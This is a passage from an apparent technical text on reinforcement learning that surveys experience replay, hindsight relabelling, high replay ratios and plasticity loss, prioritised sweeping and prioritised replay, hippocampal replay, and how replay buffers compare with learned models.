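A larger buffer holds more transitions and also older ones. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) varied buffer capacity and transition age separately while training Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 14 Atari games. They measured a transition's age as the number of updates since the agent collected it. The table gives the median percentage change in score relative to the standard settings, a capacity of one million transitions and a maximum age of 250,000 updates.

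| Transitions stored | Maximum age 25,000 | Maximum age 250,000 | Maximum age 2.5 million | Maximum age 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9 | −70.0 | −78.1 | −74.9 |
| 316,000 | +12.4 | −57.4 | −73.9 | −76.6 |
| 1 million | +16.9 | 0 | −56.8 | −77.4 |
| 3.16 million | not run | +13.0 | −16.7 | −72.1 |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3 | +28.7 | −54.6 |

Larger buffers and fresher data generally improved performance. The main exception was the largest buffer, where limiting the data's age to 250,000 updates lowered the median. Two games caused the drop, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which rewards are so rare that recent data seldom contains one.

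Every agent in the table made the same number of updates but not the same number of real steps. The replay ratio in each cell is the age of the oldest data divided by the capacity, so the agent that scored +18.3 collected ten times as much real data as the baseline. For a designer who can collect only a fixed number of real steps, only cells with equal ratios are comparable. At the standard ratio of 0.25, Rainbow scored −31.9 with a buffer of 100,000 transitions, 0 with one million and +28.7 with ten million. For Rainbow, the benefit of a larger buffer therefore outweighed the harm from older data.

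The original DQN gained only 0.1% from the same tenfold increase. Fedus and colleagues traced the difference to *n-step returns* by adding Rainbow's components to DQN, and then removing them from Rainbow, one at a time. An n-step target adds up n real rewards before it uses an estimate. In the corridor, a three-step target for going right in B reaches the dock and gives the correct 0.81 in one update, even if every other Q-value is still zero.

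This is surprising because n-step returns are not properly off-policy. If an older policy went right from B, back to B and right again, the three-step target is 0.9³ × 0.9, or about 0.66, which penalises the first action for a later detour that the robot would no longer make. Fedus and colleagues tested whether the result arises because n-step targets depend less on estimates, and found that it does not. Variance explains part of the result. An n-step target includes several chance outcomes, so it fluctuates more, and a large and varied buffer helps counteract this. When Fedus and colleagues removed a source of randomness from the games, the gain from a larger buffer shrank but did not disappear.

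Zhang and Sutton found that large replay buffers seriously harmed learning, while Fedus and colleagues found that they had no material effect on DQN. Part of the difference may come from the length of the runs. Zhang and Sutton's runs lasted fewer than a million steps, so their largest buffers still held the agent's earliest transitions at the end of training. In Fedus and colleagues' longer Atari runs, even a buffer of ten million transitions discarded most of the data.

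### Changing the goal of a stored trajectory

Replay helps little if the agent almost never succeeds, because the buffer then contains few or no rewards to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found a way for agents to learn from failures in tasks where the goal can vary. They trained a robot arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects, with a reward that indicated only whether it had completed the task.

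In Hindsight Experience Replay, the agent takes the goal g as an extra input, so its values have the form Q(s, a, g). If a robot arm tries to push a puck to point X and the puck stops at Y, the agent stores the trajectory with goal X, for which it earned no reward. It then stores a second copy with goal Y and recalculates the rewards, so this copy records a success. The puck would have moved the same way whichever goal the arm had, so the second copy is also an accurate record of the physics. The learner has to be off-policy because the agent chose its actions for goal X, and the designer needs a reward function that works for any goal.

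The substitute goal can be the final state of the attempt, but the usual version picks a random state that the agent reached later in the same attempt, according to *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019). *ACDER* (2020) reports that this worked best of four options, with four or eight substitute goals per transition. With four, 80% of the training data has substitute goals. These goals also become harder over time. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains that early ones can be reached by random movement, while later ones are closer to the goals that the designer cares about.

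In the robot-arm experiments, removing hindsight relabelling made the tasks too hard to learn, and policies trained with it in simulation also worked on a physical robot. But relabelling can mislead the agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an arm tosses a block that is equally likely to land in any of five bins, and the designer sets each bin as the goal equally often. Every relabelled copy of a toss names the bin the block hit as its goal, so every copy counts as a success. With four such copies for each original, 84% of the stored tosses aimed at any given bin succeed, although the true rate is 20%.

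### What happens with more updates per real step

DQN makes one update for every four real steps. When real steps are hard to collect, one way to need fewer of them is to train more on the data already in the buffer. *R2R2* (2026) reports that standard off-policy methods usually make only one update per step to avoid overfitting, while recent methods make up to about 20.

Extra updates help at first for the same reason that planning helped in the mazes, but too many lower performance. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), final performance rose and then fell as the replay ratio increased, and the turning point depended on the game. Performance on Bank Heist kept improving at high ratios, whereas performance on Breakout was best at low ones. Researchers have found several causes for the decline.

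Much of the research on overfitting to early data uses *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an off-policy method for continuous actions such as motor torques. SAC trains a policy network (the actor) and a Q-network (the critic). It commonly uses minibatches of 256 transitions, a setting that *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept while varying the replay ratio. At 20 updates per step, the average transition is drawn 5,120 times, compared with 8 in DQN.

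While the buffer is filling up, uniform sampling gives older transitions more of those draws than newer ones. At step t the buffer holds t transitions, so each draw picks a given one with probability 1/t. Summed over steps, this gives a transition from step i about 5,120 × ln(T/i) draws by step T. After a million steps, a transition from step 1,000 has had about 35,000 draws, and one from the halfway point about 3,500. Early transitions, which record the poor behaviour of an untrained agent, therefore get far more than an equal share of the training.

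Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) called the resulting problem the *primacy bias* in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In an extreme test, a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It never recovered, even after collecting far more data. Bad data did not explain the failure, because a fresh network learned well from the buffer of an agent that had failed through too many updates.

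After many updates, a Q-network can lose *plasticity*, the ability to fit new targets. It needs this ability throughout training because its targets change whenever its estimates or policy improve. Some of its units may output zero for every input and stop learning, or its internal features for different states may become nearly identical. New data then changes the network's predictions very little.

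Extra updates can inflate value estimates. Suppose a network has a single weight w and gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. With γ = 0.9, the transition from the first state to the second has a target of 1.8w. If w is positive, this target is above the current estimate, and with a step size of 0.1 each update on this transition multiplies w by 1.08. Ten updates more than double w, and a hundred multiply it by about 2,200.

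A transition from the second state to the end of the trip would correct this. Its target is 0, and one update on it multiplies w by 0.6, which cancels six updates on the other transition. The weight shrinks as long as the agent trains on both transitions about equally often. If the agent makes a hundred updates before it has left the second state, the values keep growing. With large networks, the missing transitions are usually ones with untried actions, because the target depends on the action the current policy would choose in the next state, and the buffer may contain no record of that action.

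Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, reran the extreme test and found that the agent's Q-values had exploded. When they rescaled the features in the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length, which limits how large its outputs can grow, agents could learn at high replay ratios without other fixes. Overfitting may therefore contribute less to the primacy bias than Nikishin and colleagues had supposed. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) similarly reports that in SAC with many updates per step, a network could recover after its features had become too alike, but not once its Q-values kept growing.

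### Resets and a little imagined data

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset the network to random weights at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They reset the entire SAC agent, but only the final part of an Atari agent's network. The score drops sharply after each reset and then recovers quickly, because the new network can train on all the stored data as soon as it is reset. It also avoids the thousands of early updates that the original network made on the first few transitions.

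D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, timed the resets by the number of updates instead of real steps, so an agent that trains more also resets more often. They raised the replay ratio to as much as 128 for SAC and 16 for an Atari agent. At a ratio of 128, half a million real steps require 64 million updates, so the method saves data but needs a lot of computation.

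Resets are awkward outside simulation because a robot that has just lost its policy may fall over. The designer also has to choose how often to reset. A gentler option is *shrink and perturb*, which scales the weights down and adds random noise. *FIRE* (2026) instead computes new weights that restore plasticity while staying close to the old ones. It matched or beat full resets, shrink and perturb, and a method that adds extra parameters. The Atari comparison covers only three games, chosen because plasticity loss is known to be severe in them.

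Other researchers change the network's design so that it needs fewer repairs. R2R2 lists ensembles of critics, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and *layer normalisation*, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard range. According to R2R2, designs with these features, such as SimBa, rival the data efficiency of model-based methods. However, FIRE reports that SAC with SimBa had failed to benefit from replay ratios above 1 without resets. A better architecture evidently helps at a given replay ratio, but it does not always make a higher ratio useful.

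Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2025) addressed the missing actions in *MAD-TD* (model-augmented data for temporal-difference learning). Their agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate only 5% of the critic's training data, which would be about 13 transitions in a minibatch of 256. For each one, the agent takes a real state from the buffer, chooses the action that the current policy would take there, and uses the model to predict the reward and next state. This gives the critic targets for the actions whose values it would otherwise extrapolate, which reduces overestimation. The method remained stable at high replay ratios without resets and was competitive on the hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots.

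Keeping the share of model-generated data small matters because the model also has errors. MBPO, a Dyna-style method that builds on SAC, takes up to 95% of each training batch from its model. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) found that MBPO did worse than plain SAC on many Control Suite tasks, and that remedies for plasticity loss and overestimation did not consistently bring it up to SAC's performance.

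### Learning without a buffer

A replay buffer takes up memory, delays the effect of new events and keeps data that may be out of date. In the corridor, if a door closes between C and D, Dyna-Q overwrites its record after the first failed attempt, but a replay buffer keeps supplying successful crossings until the last of them is old enough to be deleted. Zhang and Sutton called experience replay "heavily flawed" and urged researchers to find a full replacement.

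Parallel environments can replace the shuffling. If a thousand copies of the agent act in a thousand simulations, each step yields a thousand transitions from different situations, and the agent can train on them at once and then discard them. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (2016) was an early method of this kind. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to Q-learning. Its agent uses layer normalisation, has no buffer or target network, and trained up to 50 times faster than standard DQN. However, parallel environments are not a substitute for reusing data unless a fast simulator makes new transitions quick to generate. Few laboratories can run a thousand physical robots.

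*Streaming* learners go further and use a single environment. They update once on each transition and then discard it, as the original Q-learning did. This was unstable with neural networks for years, a problem Elsayed and colleagues named the *stream barrier* in 2024. They made streaming work through several changes, which *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) lists as layer normalisation, careful initial weights, a better-behaved optimiser and *eligibility traces*. An eligibility trace is a fading record of the agent's recent states and actions. When the corridor robot first reaches the dock, the trace lets it update all four cells at once, with smaller changes for earlier cells, so the reward spreads back without any stored transitions.

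Streaming agents still learn less from each step than agents with a buffer. To narrow the gap, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, trained the network to predict its own future internal features as well as values, so that the agent learns more from each transition before discarding it. This extra task at first made training unstable because consecutive transitions are so alike, and the researchers had to adjust the direction of the updates to stabilize it. Their agent outperformed earlier streaming methods on three collections of games and can train on a few CPU cores.

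*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes that streaming agents on robots have learned from scratch to reach for a target with an arm and to steer a Roomba, but that four-legged walking and object handling remain difficult and inefficient to learn this way. The paper therefore studies streaming as a way for robots to keep adapting to new conditions, where the transitions in an old buffer may no longer be accurate.

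## Choosing which experience to update first

Before each planning update, the agent picks a state and action, and most picks achieve nothing. The corridor robot needed three planning updates in the right order to carry the reward back to A, but twelve on average with random draws. In a corridor of n cells, these figures are n − 1 and n(n − 1), so with 100 cells the robot needs 99 well-chosen updates or about 9,900 random ones.

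Random draws are even less useful when the buffer is full of failures. *Prioritized Experience Replay*, by Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind, illustrates this with a task called Blind Cliffwalk, a row of states in which one action leads onwards and the other ends the episode. The buffer holds the outcome of every possible sequence of actions. With 16 states, only one of its 131,070 transitions contains a reward, so an agent drawing at random would need 131,070 draws on average to find it. An agent with an oracle, which always picked the transition that most reduced the total error, learned exponentially faster. Real agents have no oracle, so search control relies on more easily computed signs that an update will matter.

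### Prioritised sweeping

*Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) and *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework* (Peng and Williams, 1993) independently proposed very similar methods. In Moore and Atkeson's version, the agent builds a model by counting the outcomes of each action. It also records each state's *predecessors*, the states from which some action has led to it. It keeps the states waiting for an update in a *priority queue*, a list with the most urgent first.

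1. After each real transition, update the model and put the state that the agent has just left at the top of the queue.
2. Take the top state s off the queue and recompute V(s) from the model, averaging over the recorded outcomes of each action. Call the size of the change Δ.
3. For each predecessor p and each action a that can lead from p to s, multiply Δ by the model's probability that a leads there. The result indicates how much the value of p might change. If it is higher than the priority p already has, raise p to it.
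4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the planning time runs out or the queue is empty.

Many versions add a threshold to step 3 and ignore any state whose priority falls below it. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) uses a default threshold of 0.01. With that threshold, an action that leads to s only once in a hundred tries adds the state it was taken from to the queue only if V(s) changes by at least 1.

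When the corridor robot reaches the dock, V(D) rises from 0 to 1 and C enters the queue with priority 1. Updating C raises its value to 0.9 and adds B to the queue, and updating B adds A. The robot has not recorded any predecessor of A, so the queue is empty after A is updated and planning stops. If the robot had once gone left from D to C, D would count as a predecessor of C and rejoin the queue, but updating D would not change its value or add any states to the queue.

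In an earlier conference paper, *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moore and Atkeson measured the savings on a task in which a rod has to move and turn through a maze with up to 15,000 states. They compared their method with a version of Dyna that used similarly optimistic exploration but chose its updates at random.

| Method | Updates per real step | Real steps to converge | Computing time |
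|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | 100 | 55,000 | 1,500 seconds |
| Dyna | 2,000 | 21,000 | 2,900 seconds |
| Prioritised sweeping | 100 | 14,000 | 330 seconds |
| Prioritised sweeping | 2,000 | 13,500 | no extra time |

Even with twenty times as many updates, Dyna needed more real steps than prioritised sweeping. Prioritised sweeping gained almost nothing from more updates, which suggests that 100 well-chosen updates were enough to learn nearly everything it could from each new transition.

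Prioritised sweeping's advantage over Dyna shrinks when outcomes depend on chance. In a maze with 4,528 states, prioritised sweeping needed 59,000 real steps and Dyna 245,000. When the maze randomly altered half of the agent's moves, they needed 200,000 and 310,000. One likely reason is that each change in value then has only a small effect on each of many predecessor states. On another problem, Kaelbling (1996), in *Prioritized Sweeping / Queue-Dyna*, reports that prioritised sweeping needed about half as many real steps as Dyna and a third of the computation.

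The full average in step 2 takes longer to compute when an action has many possible outcomes. *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (Van Seijen and Sutton, 2013) reduces the computation time by updating a value to reflect a change in one successor at a time.

### Prioritised experience replay

A replay buffer has no list of predecessors, so Schaul and colleagues ranked transitions by their temporal-difference errors instead. The priority of transition i is pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where δᵢ is the error the agent found when it last replayed the transition, and ε is a small constant that gives every transition some chance of selection. The agent draws transition i with probability

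P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect the draw. At α = 0, all transitions are equally likely. At α = 1, a transition with ten times the priority of another is drawn ten times as often, and at α = 0.6 about four times as often. A new transition has no known error, so it enters the buffer with the highest priority so far. A *rank-based* variant sets pᵢ to 1 divided by the transition's position when sorted by error, so a few extreme errors have less effect.

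Always replaying the transition with the largest error is simpler and worked on Blind Cliffwalk. But a transition with a small error on its first replay might never be replayed again, and a network could overfit to the few that are.

Recomputing every error after each update would take too long, so the agent updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. Priorities can therefore be out of date, even in the corridor. Suppose the robot has replayed each of its four transitions once, in the order they happened, with a step size of 1. The transition from C now has a true error of 0.9, because D has just gained value, but its stored error is still 0. The transition from D has a stored error of 1, although its estimate is now correct. The robot will therefore probably replay D again, find no error, and go back to drawing transitions almost at random. Schaul and colleagues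 suggest adding each replayed transition's error to the priority of the transition just before it, which lets the reward spread backwards. Unlike prioritised sweeping, this reaches only the predecessor in the recorded trip.

### The bias and the importance weights

Uneven sampling changes the values that the agent converges to. Suppose the buffer holds five attempts to enter a faulty dock, of which one earned a reward of 1 and four ended with 0. The correct estimate from this data is the average, 0.2. If the current estimate is q and α = 1, the robot draws the success in proportion to 1 − q and each failure in proportion to q (ignoring ε). Each draw also moves the estimate in proportion to its error, so the upward and downward changes balance when

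(1 − q)² = 4q²

which gives q = 1/3. The robot overrates the dock because it replays its one success too often.

To correct this, the agent multiplies each update by an *importance weight*

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. It then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that they can only make updates smaller. At β = 1 the weights cancel the uneven sampling exactly, and the estimate for the dock returns to 0.2. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, it settles at about 0.27.

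Those were the starting values for the main Atari agent, and β then rose steadily to 1 by the end of training. Schaul and colleagues reasoned that a small bias does little harm early on, when the policy and targets are changing anyway. Prioritisation still has an effect at β = 1, because the agent makes many small updates on a surprising transition instead of a few large ones, which can disrupt a neural network. In a test on a few games, full correction slowed early learning compared with no correction but reduced the risk of settling too soon on a poor policy.

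Prioritised replay achieved record Atari scores in 2015. It raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Double DQN, a later version that overestimates values less, had a median of 111% over 57 games. Rank-based priorities raised this only to 113%, while priorities proportional to the error raised it to 128%. Both variants reached Double DQN's final level in less than half the training time. These scores come from a single training run per game, so the two-point gain could easily be chance, but learning was faster across many games. Prioritised replay became a standard part of later agents.

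### Searching in continuous states

If a state consists of a position and a speed, the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. A list of the states that led to a given state would usually have one entry, so prioritised sweeping would find few earlier states to update.

*Organizing Experience* (Pan, Zaheer and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that stores a representative set of real transitions and can generate a state's predecessors. To predict forwards, the model picks a stored transition that has the same action and starts near the given state, then samples an outcome close to the recorded one. To predict backwards, it looks for one that ends near the given state instead, then samples a starting state.

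In grid worlds small enough for tabular methods, Dyna with priorities and predecessors beat every form of replay, by a larger margin in larger worlds. Without predecessors, Dyna did worse with a prioritised queue than with random sampling. Prioritised replay did slightly worse than uniform replay when moves were reliable and much worse when they sometimes failed. In a continuous task where a fish swims against a current, no replay agent came within 85% of the best possible reward in 20,000 steps, while all the Dyna agents with the new model did. These environments are tiny, and Dyna with a neural-network model did poorly because the network learned too slowly.

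Backward models are also hard to define, as Aminmansour and colleagues point out, because the correct backward prediction, unlike the correct forward prediction, changes with the policy. For example, going left takes the corridor robot from B to A, but it also leaves the robot in A if it started there. If the robot went left and is now in A, the chance that it came from B depends on how often its policy goes left in each cell.

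Pan, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Hill Climbing on Value Estimates for Search-control in Dyna*, avoided predecessors altogether. Their agent, HC-Dyna, takes a state from the buffer and repeatedly shifts it in the direction in which the estimated value rises fastest:

s ← s + η∇V(s) + noise

where η is a step size. The network's weights stay fixed during the climb, and only the imagined state moves. The agent adds the states along the path to its search-control queue, asks the model what the current policy's action would lead to in each, and trains on a mixture of these transitions and real ones. The noise helps the climb across flat regions. The method also rescales the variables and pushes impossible states back into the allowed range.

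On four small control tasks, HC-Dyna never did worse than DQN with uniform replay and sometimes did much better, even with a learned model. In one grid world, 27.8% of the states in its queue were in the high-value region near the goal, compared with 0.2% of those in the replay buffer. Intermediate states also mattered, since sampling mostly from the highest-value states worked less well than following whole paths from low to high values. Surprisingly, climbing the agent's own value estimates worked better than climbing the optimal values. One explanation is that the agent is about to visit the regions it wrongly rates highly, so correcting those estimates in advance saves real steps.

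An equal mix of imagined and real transitions worked best, even when the agent had a perfect model, so the real data did more than dilute the model's errors. Hill climbing would be harder with camera images, because most small changes to an image produce one that the camera could not take.

*Frequency-based Search-control in Dyna* (2020) instead climbs towards states where the value function changes quickly and is therefore hard to learn. Combining this measure with the value itself, by adding or multiplying them, did not work well because the climb could end in states that scored highly on neither.

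### Outdated priorities and missing states

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) examined why error-based priorities help. They proved that, when fitting a function to fixed targets, drawing examples in proportion to their errors and minimising the squared error gives the same average update direction as drawing examples uniformly and minimising the cubed error. The 1/3 in the dock example is the estimate that minimises the cubed error. They also proved that the cubed error can fall faster early in training, when errors are large.

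The speed result explains less than it seems to, because the two updates differ in size by a factor equal to the average error, which shrinks during training. In the paper's numerical example, all 1,000 data points start with the same error, so prioritised sampling would draw them equally often and gain nothing over uniform sampling.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. The equivalence holds only if every example's error is recomputed after every update, but prioritised replay recomputes errors only for the examples in the latest minibatch. When they fitted a small network to a noisy curve, updating all the priorities gave much better results than updating only the sampled ones. It also helped on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Prioritised replay also has limited coverage, because it can rank only the states in the buffer. With just 400 training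 examples, even fully updated priorities had a much smaller advantage over uniform sampling. On two simulated walking robots, ordinary replay beat prioritised replay.

Refreshing every transition's error before each update is impractical for large buffers. With a million stored transitions and minibatches of 32, it requires computing 31,250 times as many errors per update. Schaul and colleagues had anticipated the problem and proposed a *staleness bonus*, which raises a transition's priority the longer it goes without a replay. This guarantees that the agent eventually revisits every transition, but it cannot add states that the buffer lacks.

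Pan, Mei and colleagues propose Dyna-TD, which addresses both weaknesses by hill climbing on the size of the temporal-difference error. It computes each error with the current network and can reach states the agent has never visited. It consistently beat prioritised replay on four small tasks, although the main comparison gave it a perfect model of the environment. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same sampling formula and addresses the problem of ageing data for language and vision-language models.

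### Surprise that the agent cannot learn from

A large error may reflect chance rather than a mistake in the estimate. Even after the robot has learned the correct value of 0.2 for the faulty dock, each success still produces an error of 0.8 and each failure an error of 0.2. Schaul and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2015 and tried ranking transitions by how much their error had recently changed instead, but this did no better in Atari games, which are nearly deterministic.

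Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed a priority that separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

pᵢ = ½ log(1 + E / A)

Here E estimates the uncertainty that more training could remove, and A estimates the randomness that would remain. The agent trains an ensemble of ten predictors, each of which estimates a distribution of possible returns. It calculates E from the disagreement among the predictors and the distance between their average and the target, and A from the spread of their averaged distribution. A transition therefore gets a high priority only if the agent can still learn from it and the data is not too noisy.

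In a test on five gambling machines with the same average payout but different amounts of noise, ordinary prioritised replay kept sampling the noisiest machines. The new method sampled the steadier machines more often and learned the averages almost as well as a method with access to the true errors. On 57 Atari games, it had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that ranked transitions by temporal-difference error, so the ensemble alone does not explain the gain. The results average only three runs per game, and the method did somewhat worse on a few games, such as Breakout. The ensemble made each training iteration about 12% slower on a GPU and 60% slower on a CPU.

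### Gain, need and replay in the hippocampus

Animals' brains also replay experience. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes how these cells also fire spontaneously during rest and pauses in a task, in sequences that retrace past routes. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain chooses these sequences much as an ideal version of Dyna would choose its updates.

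*Exploring replay* sets out their reasoning. An update is worth making only if it changes what the animal will do, and only if the animal will be in a position to do it. The value of updating a state s is therefore the product of two quantities:

Gain = Σₐ [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] × Q_new(s, a)

Need = Σᵢ γⁱ × Pr(the animal is in s after i steps)

where π_old(a | s) and π_new(a | s) are the probabilities of choosing action a in s before and after the update. Gain is the extra return from the improved choice in s, and need is the expected number of future visits to s, with later visits discounted.

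Suppose the corridor robot has just found the dock, only Q(D, right) is above zero, and the robot chooses at random between equal values. Updating (C, right) raises its value to 0.9 and changes the policy in C from an even choice to always going right, for a gain of 0.45. Updating (B, right) or (A, right) first would gain nothing, so gain favours replay that runs backwards from the reward. If the robot is in A and about to walk straight to the dock, the need for A, B, C and D is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so need favours replay that starts at the robot's position and runs forwards. Mattar and Daw used this contrast to explain why rats often replay routes backwards after a reward and forwards before setting out.

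Gain can also differ from temporal-difference error. If the robot already goes right in C and learns that going left is worth 0.729 instead of 0, the error is large, but the gain is zero because the policy does not change. However, an agent has to work out the result of an update before it can calculate the gain, and by then it has done most of the computation for that update. The theory therefore describes the best order of updates without giving an efficient way to find it.

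Several observations fit the theory. Rodents replay places they recently visited, might visit next or associate with unusually large rewards, according to *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* reports that replays recorded from rats in a maze closely resemble the routes imagined by a neural network that had learned when to plan. But simpler rules, such as replaying whatever is recent or rewarding, would produce some of the same patterns.

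Other evidence suggests that replay serves memory. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* cites tasks with several separate experiences, in which the routes animals replay do not match the ones they prefer to take. Its model reproduces existing findings using only principles of memory, without assuming that replay improves behaviour.

*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found signs in humans that replay serves both planning and memory. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful, as Mattar and Daw's theory would predict. After they learned the result, when they had no choice to make, they replayed a path more if they had visited it less often in the recent past. A rule that multiplies by need would usually rank those paths low, but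 replaying them would help keep them in memory.

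## Replay buffers compared with learned models

A learned model takes more computation to train and query than a replay buffer, so it is worth adding only if it does something the buffer cannot. Van Hasselt and colleagues argued that one common way of using a model should have no advantage over replay and can make learning unstable, but that other uses are more promising.

### Querying a model only where the agent has been

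The argument is about an agent that picks a stored state, uses a model to generate the reward and next state, and then applies an ordinary model-free update such as Q-learning.

1. The update depends only on the transition, so identical transitions produce identical updates whether they come from a buffer or a model.
2. Suppose a model reproduces every observed transition perfectly. If the agent queries it only about states and actions in the buffer, the model returns what the buffer already holds.
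3. Real models are imperfect. Where a generated transition differs from the stored one, the stored one is a true sample of the environment.
4. Therefore, all else being equal, an agent that uses an imperfect model in this way should learn no better than an agent that uses replay.

After the corridor robot's first trip, Dyna-Q's table and a replay buffer contain the same four transitions, so planning with either has the same effect. If a neural network replaces the table, it may predict that going right in C leaves the robot halfway into a wall, an error the buffer cannot make because it returns only transitions the robot has experienced.

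Step 3 is weaker when outcomes depend on chance. If a faulty dock opened on the robot's only attempt, replay will treat it as if it always opens. A model that has learned from many similar docks might predict a 20% chance of success, which is closer to the truth. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude only that the imperfect model should "probably" not help.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument applies only to state–action pairs that the agent has tried. Many Dyna-style agents start from a stored state but choose the imagined action with their current policy, and the buffer may have no record of that action in that state. MAD-TD used its model to predict the results of such actions, and stabilised training by generating 5% of its data this way. The benefit depends on how well the model generalises to untried actions, for which it has the least data.

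A model can also save memory. Each stored transition takes up space, whereas a neural network has a fixed size and may stay accurate about events that a buffer of the same size would have had to discard. But the model needs more computation, because generating an Atari screen requires a pass through a large network, while replay only has to look up a stored one.

An agent can use a model to plan from its current state, even if it has never been in that exact state. A model can also generate states that might have led to a given state, as Pan and colleagues' model did.

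### Exact equivalence for linear values

Researchers have proved that, in one setting, a model and the raw data give the same value estimates. Suppose the agent describes each state s by a list of n numbers, the state's *features* φ(s), and estimates its value as a weighted sum, θᵀφ(s). A linear model uses the same features to predict the next state's features as Fφ(s) and the reward as bᵀφ(s), where F is a matrix and b is a vector.

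Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, compared two ways of finding θ. A model-free learner can use temporal-difference (TD) learning, or calculate the weights at which TD learning would settle directly from the data, a method called *least-squares temporal-difference learning* (LSTD). A model-based learner can fit F and b by least squares and then solve the model exactly:

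θ = (I − γFᵀ)⁻¹ b

where I is the identity matrix. Parr and colleagues proved that both methods give the same θ. The policy must be fixed, both methods must use the same features and weight the states in the same way, and a solution must exist. It does if repeated predictions of the features grow by a factor of less than 1/γ per step in the long run. Otherwise the model assigns unlimited value to some states.

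The proof also shows that the remaining error, the gap between the values and a one-step lookahead, equals the linear model's error in predicting rewards plus γ times its errors in predicting the next features, weighted by θ. A designer can therefore look for better features by checking what the linear model fails to predict, even if the agent never plans with that model.

Van Seijen and Sutton (2015) proved in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay* that a model-based method for evaluating a policy and a model-free method with replay can produce exactly the same sequence of value functions, so that they match throughout learning as well as at the end. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that exhaustive replay with linear TD(λ), which blends targets of different lengths, gives the same result as a single pass through the data with the corresponding version of LSTD.

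*True Online TD-Replan(λ)* (Altahhan, 2025) describes a method that gives the same weights as replaying the agent's whole history in order after every step, without storing that history. It keeps an n × n matrix and a few vectors that summarise the effect of all past updates, so the computation per step depends on the number of features and not on how long the agent has been running. The method outperformed linear Dyna in tests on a random walk and on predicting signals from muscle sensors. Its summary of past updates could be classed as either a buffer or a model, depending largely on how those terms are defined.

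These equivalences do not extend easily to neural networks or to an agent that changes its policy. Parr and colleagues' theorem still applies to each round in which an agent evaluates a fixed policy, but it does not guarantee that the sequence of policies will converge.

### When linear Dyna converges

Solving the model exactly requires inverting a matrix. Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2012), in *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, studied an agent that instead draws imagined features φ, predicts what follows, and makes a TD update:

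θ ← θ + α (bᵀφ + γθᵀFφ − θᵀφ) φ

They proved that θ converges with probability 1 to the exact solution above under these conditions:

- The step sizes satisfy the same two sums as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem.
- The *numerical radius* of F, which is the largest value of xᵀFx over vectors x of length 1, is at most 1.
- The agent draws the features independently from a fixed distribution, and their size is bounded.
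- The draws vary in every direction of the feature space.

The result does not depend on which features the agent draws most often. At the solution, the TD error is zero for every φ, so no choice of φ can move the weights away from it. Sutton and colleagues used this freedom to extend prioritised sweeping from states to features. They also proved that if F and b are the least-squares fit to a dataset whose features vary in every direction, planning converges to the LSTD solution for that dataset. A different update that follows the true gradient of the squared error converges for any F, as long as the exact solution exists.

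The theorem covers policy evaluation with a fixed linear model. If F predicts that features will keep growing, ordinary TD planning can diverge.

### The deadly triad in replay and in Dyna

Both replay and Dyna can combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. This combination, called the *deadly triad*, can make value estimates grow without limit. The risk arises when the agent rarely updates the states whose values it uses in its targets.

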